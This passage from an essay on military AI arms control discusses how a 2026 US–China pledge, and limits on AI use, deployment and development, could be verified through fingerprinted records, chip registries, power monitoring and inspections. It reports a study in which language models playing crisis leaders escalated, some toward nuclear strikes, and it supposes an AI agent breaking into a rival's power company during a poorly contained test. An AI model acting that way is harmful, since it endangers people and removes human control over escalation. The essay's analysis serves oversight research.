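They went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving more than one version of the promise. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another, neither side will launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

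The difference matters when a general orders a thousand drones into an area and lets each choose its own target. That order clearly satisfies the second version, and the general could argue that it also satisfies the first. Neither version would have changed much in the Iran campaign, since people ordered the strikes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work.

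### Use, deployment and development

States can limit how armies use AI, which systems they deploy, or which models anyone develops. Inspectors would need different evidence to verify each kind of limit.

The Trump–Xi understanding limits how AI is used. To check compliance, an inspector would have to reconstruct a decision, including what the software proposed, who approved it, what that person could see and how long they had. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who work on arms control for robotic weapons, suggested a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, an army would keep a record of the evidence and of the person responsible. It would run the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and give only the fingerprint to a treaty organisation. Changing even one word would change the fingerprint. If another state later questioned the attack,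 the army would hand over the record, and the organisation could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

This would protect most military secrets, because the organisation would see only the records of disputed attacks. But a fingerprint can't show that a record was true when it was made, that the army recorded every attack, or that the officer who approved a target spent more than two seconds reviewing it.

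A limit on deployment might forbid armies from putting autonomous targeting software on a missile or connecting a language model to nuclear command. Inspectors would have to check which software each machine is running, and check again after every update. Fingerprints could also help here, by showing that a drone's software matches a version the inspectors have approved. But someone would first have to examine that version, and the inspectors would need to trust the device that reads the drone's software.

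A limit on development could cap the size of training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would look for chips, electricity use and records of computation. This is the easiest kind of limit to verify, but no government has accepted an international one.

### Megawatts and kilowatts

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs so much electricity. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI, would draw 140 megawatts if each accelerator drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. That is roughly what 100,000 American homes use on average. Such a site needs a large substation and high-voltage lines, as well as long rows of cooling equipment because nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat.

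A finished model can run on much less hardware. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200s can hold them in its 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory. It draws about 10 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car, while the training cluster draws 14,000 times as much. A satellite could not pick out this server in an office building, and an army could also put it on a ship or in a bunker.

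Better training methods make smaller sites more useful over time. On the assumptions used earlier for export controls, a 100-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 H200s, which would draw about 41 megawatts. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold a year, a state could train an equally capable model with about 7 megawatts a year later and 1.1 megawatts after two years, which is about as much as many factories and hospitals use.

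Running AI models on a very large scale is visible to outsiders because it uses so much electricity. An intelligence service with 10,000 servers, each drawing 10 kilowatts, would need 100 megawatts. Outsiders would notice that much power use, but they couldn't tell from it what the computers were doing.

### Counting chips and watching from outside

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced accelerator and where it is. Manufacturers already give chips serial numbers, so governments could start registering new ones fairly soon. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 percent of the chips a state has declared are missing, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*. For a sample of 300, that is about 95 percent, whether the state declared 100,000 chips or a million.

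The calculation covers only declared chips. A military that had smuggled in 10,000 others, or bought them before the registry opened, could pass every check. A trusted server can also help confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 200 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software based on this idea. The software needs a network connection, but classified computers are usually cut off from outside networks.

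Satellites can find large construction projects, substations and cooling systems. This is the most mature method, and researchers outside government already use satellite images and building permits to track commercial data centres. Heat sensors and electricity grid records can show whether a site is operating. A state could try to hide a site by building underground, generating its own power, or putting a military cluster beside an aluminium smelter that uses far more electricity. It could also split the chips among many smaller sites, though training one model across distant sites is slower and more difficult.

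A detailed power meter might show whether a data center is training a model or serving users. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the power draw swings up and down. Serving many users tends to produce a less regular pattern. But the owner could disguise the swings with batteries or dummy calculations, which some operators already use to protect the grid. A government would also be reluctant to let a rival install a meter at a classified site.

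### Going inside

On-site inspectors could count chips, check that network cables match the declared layout, and take samples from computers. Counting equipment is easy, and inspectors of other weapons have long worked with covered equipment and fixed routes through a building, which protect the host's secrets. Those techniques work less well when the secret is what the computers are doing. A military would also worry that inspectors who learned where its best computers were could help a rival choose targets.

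Records that the chips help produce could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model's parameters, and the developer keeps a full record of the training. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to repeat short pieces of the run on trusted computers. If the fingerprints match and the recorded work accounts for the chips' time, the developer has probably not hidden a large run.

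No state has used this system to enforce an agreement. It also depends on chips that their owner cannot tamper with, and that owner may be a government with excellent engineers and years to work on them. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The keys also let them get around protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Manufacturers can improve their designs, but a verification system for great powers would have to withstand much better-funded attacks.

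Each side would also have to trust the manufacturer of the monitoring hardware. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied that there were any. China would be very unlikely to let American-designed hardware monitor a PLA data centre, and the Pentagon would not accept Huawei's. The problem is worse for classified work, because a compromised device could leak secrets through even a tiny record sent out of the building.

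Even if inspectors obtained a full copy of a military model, they would have trouble judging it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compare this problem with inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors told the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers, but experts do not agree on any method that would prove how it will behave in a crisis.

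In one experiment, five language models played leaders in simulated international crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. These were old models in artificial settings, so the results are poor evidence about current military systems. But they do show why reading a model's stated purpose, or testing it a few times, would not be enough to verify limits on its use. An inspector who runs a hundred simulated crises could easily miss a dangerous action that occurs once in ten thousand.

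### Spies and insiders

Intelligence agencies can monitor another state's military AI work without its permission. They can intercept messages, recruit officials, track chip purchases and notice when leading researchers stop publishing. These methods are mature and offer the best chance of finding an undeclared site. Classified facilities make the work harder, but agencies are used to dealing with them.

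Intelligence findings are difficult to use in a treaty. A government that publishes its evidence may expose the person who supplied it, but if it withholds the evidence, other countries have to take its word. Smaller states also have to rely on what larger ones choose to share. Spies who check for compliance can also steal what they find, so both sides have reason to treat the checking as an attack.

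Insiders can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as an order to exceed a limit or a false entry in a log. A large training project needs many engineers, any of whom could leak. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks at AI companies. But a classified project can employ fewer people, vet them and threaten them with prison. American staff with clearances can take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress, but they cannot lawfully give secrets to an international inspector. Chinese staff would risk far more. A treaty could require members to allow such reports, though a government planning to cheat would be the least likely to comply.

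### Is verification feasible?

The optimists point out that no single check has to be perfect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, interviews and whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually use these approaches to verify compliance with rules on AI development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips. They also say many of the tools do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

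Several layers of verification are more likely to catch a violation than one. If each of three independent checks has a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 percent. In the earlier game between two states, restraint needed a 50 percent chance of detection when the penalty was 2, so the three checks would be enough together but not individually.

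Classified facilities weaken this argument because the checks are no longer independent. If the military refuses entry, inspectors lose their visit, their power meter and their chip records at once. They may be left with a satellite image and whatever spies can find, which brings the chance of detection back towards 40 percent. The optimistic case is therefore much stronger for civilian data centres than for military ones, and a state that wanted to cheat would have reason to put its chips in military facilities.

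Fujimoto and Benz instead propose monitoring and limiting compute only in military AI. They hope this would avoid burdening civilian research, and they offer a hypothesis for others to test, that compute might predict danger better in military systems than in general ones. This seems doubtful for drones, which need very little compute. A military-only limit would also still let an army use a model that a civilian company had trained, so it would miss the most important dual-use case.

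Another possible compromise is to let each state keep a small sealed military site and measure only the electricity going in. With an allowance of 5 megawatts, the site could run about 3,600 H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 810 days. Inspectors could therefore be fairly sure, without examining the computers, that the state was not secretly training a new frontier model there. But if the computation needed to reach the same capability fell sixfold in a year, the run would then take only 135 days, and more efficient chips would shorten it further. The allowance would have to shrink regularly, which militaries would dislike. It would also not limit the use of finished models, since 5 megawatts could power about 500 servers running them.

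Many military officials would reject even this. According to Fujimoto and Benz, they worry about revealing weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Some critics also argue that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting a balance of power that had kept states cautious. That objection seems weak against a rule that keeps a human in nuclear launch decisions, because neither side gives up much of its power to retaliate. It is more serious against a limit on AI that one state relies on to make up for having fewer soldiers or ships.

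The intrusiveness of inspections is a strong objection to a comprehensive treaty now. The lapse of the last American–Russian nuclear treaty shows how little interest there is in inspections, even of weapons that inspectors know how to count. Intrusiveness is a weaker objection to research on verification, since states could try the tools first in commercial data centres. The tools would take years to build and test. If a serious accident later made leaders want an agreement, they would be in a much better position with working equipment than with only ideas.

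### Confidence-building measures

Many arms control specialists would start with confidence-building measures, which make states' behaviour easier to predict without limiting their weapons. Examples include notifying a rival before a large exercise, publishing rules on autonomous weapons, and explaining how an army tests them. In 2021, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 deal between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Their agreement could cover, for instance, how a drone ship signals that it has no crew and how close it may come to another country's vessel.

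The 2026 talks between the United States and China mostly belong in this category. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises. Their militaries' working group on crisis communication, which is not specifically about AI, met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

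These measures take little effort and address a real danger. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a badly contained test, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating it as the start of a war. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) treats the planned incident line as a way to reduce risk, although the September summit produced no formal AI agreement. But a line works only if someone answers it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

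Confidence-building also does little to limit deliberate competition. It can build the trust that a stag hunt requires, but it does not raise the chance of catching a state that plans to cheat. A government could use talks about testing and hotlines to look responsible while building whatever military AI it wants.

An explanation after an accident also has to be believable. Fujimoto and Benz warn that a government may be unable to explain why its AI system attacked something, or to promise that it won't happen again. The fingerprinted records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed could help, even without a treaty. If Washington had lodged the fingerprints before the accident, it could show Beijing the matching record and prove that nobody had written it afterwards to support its explanation.
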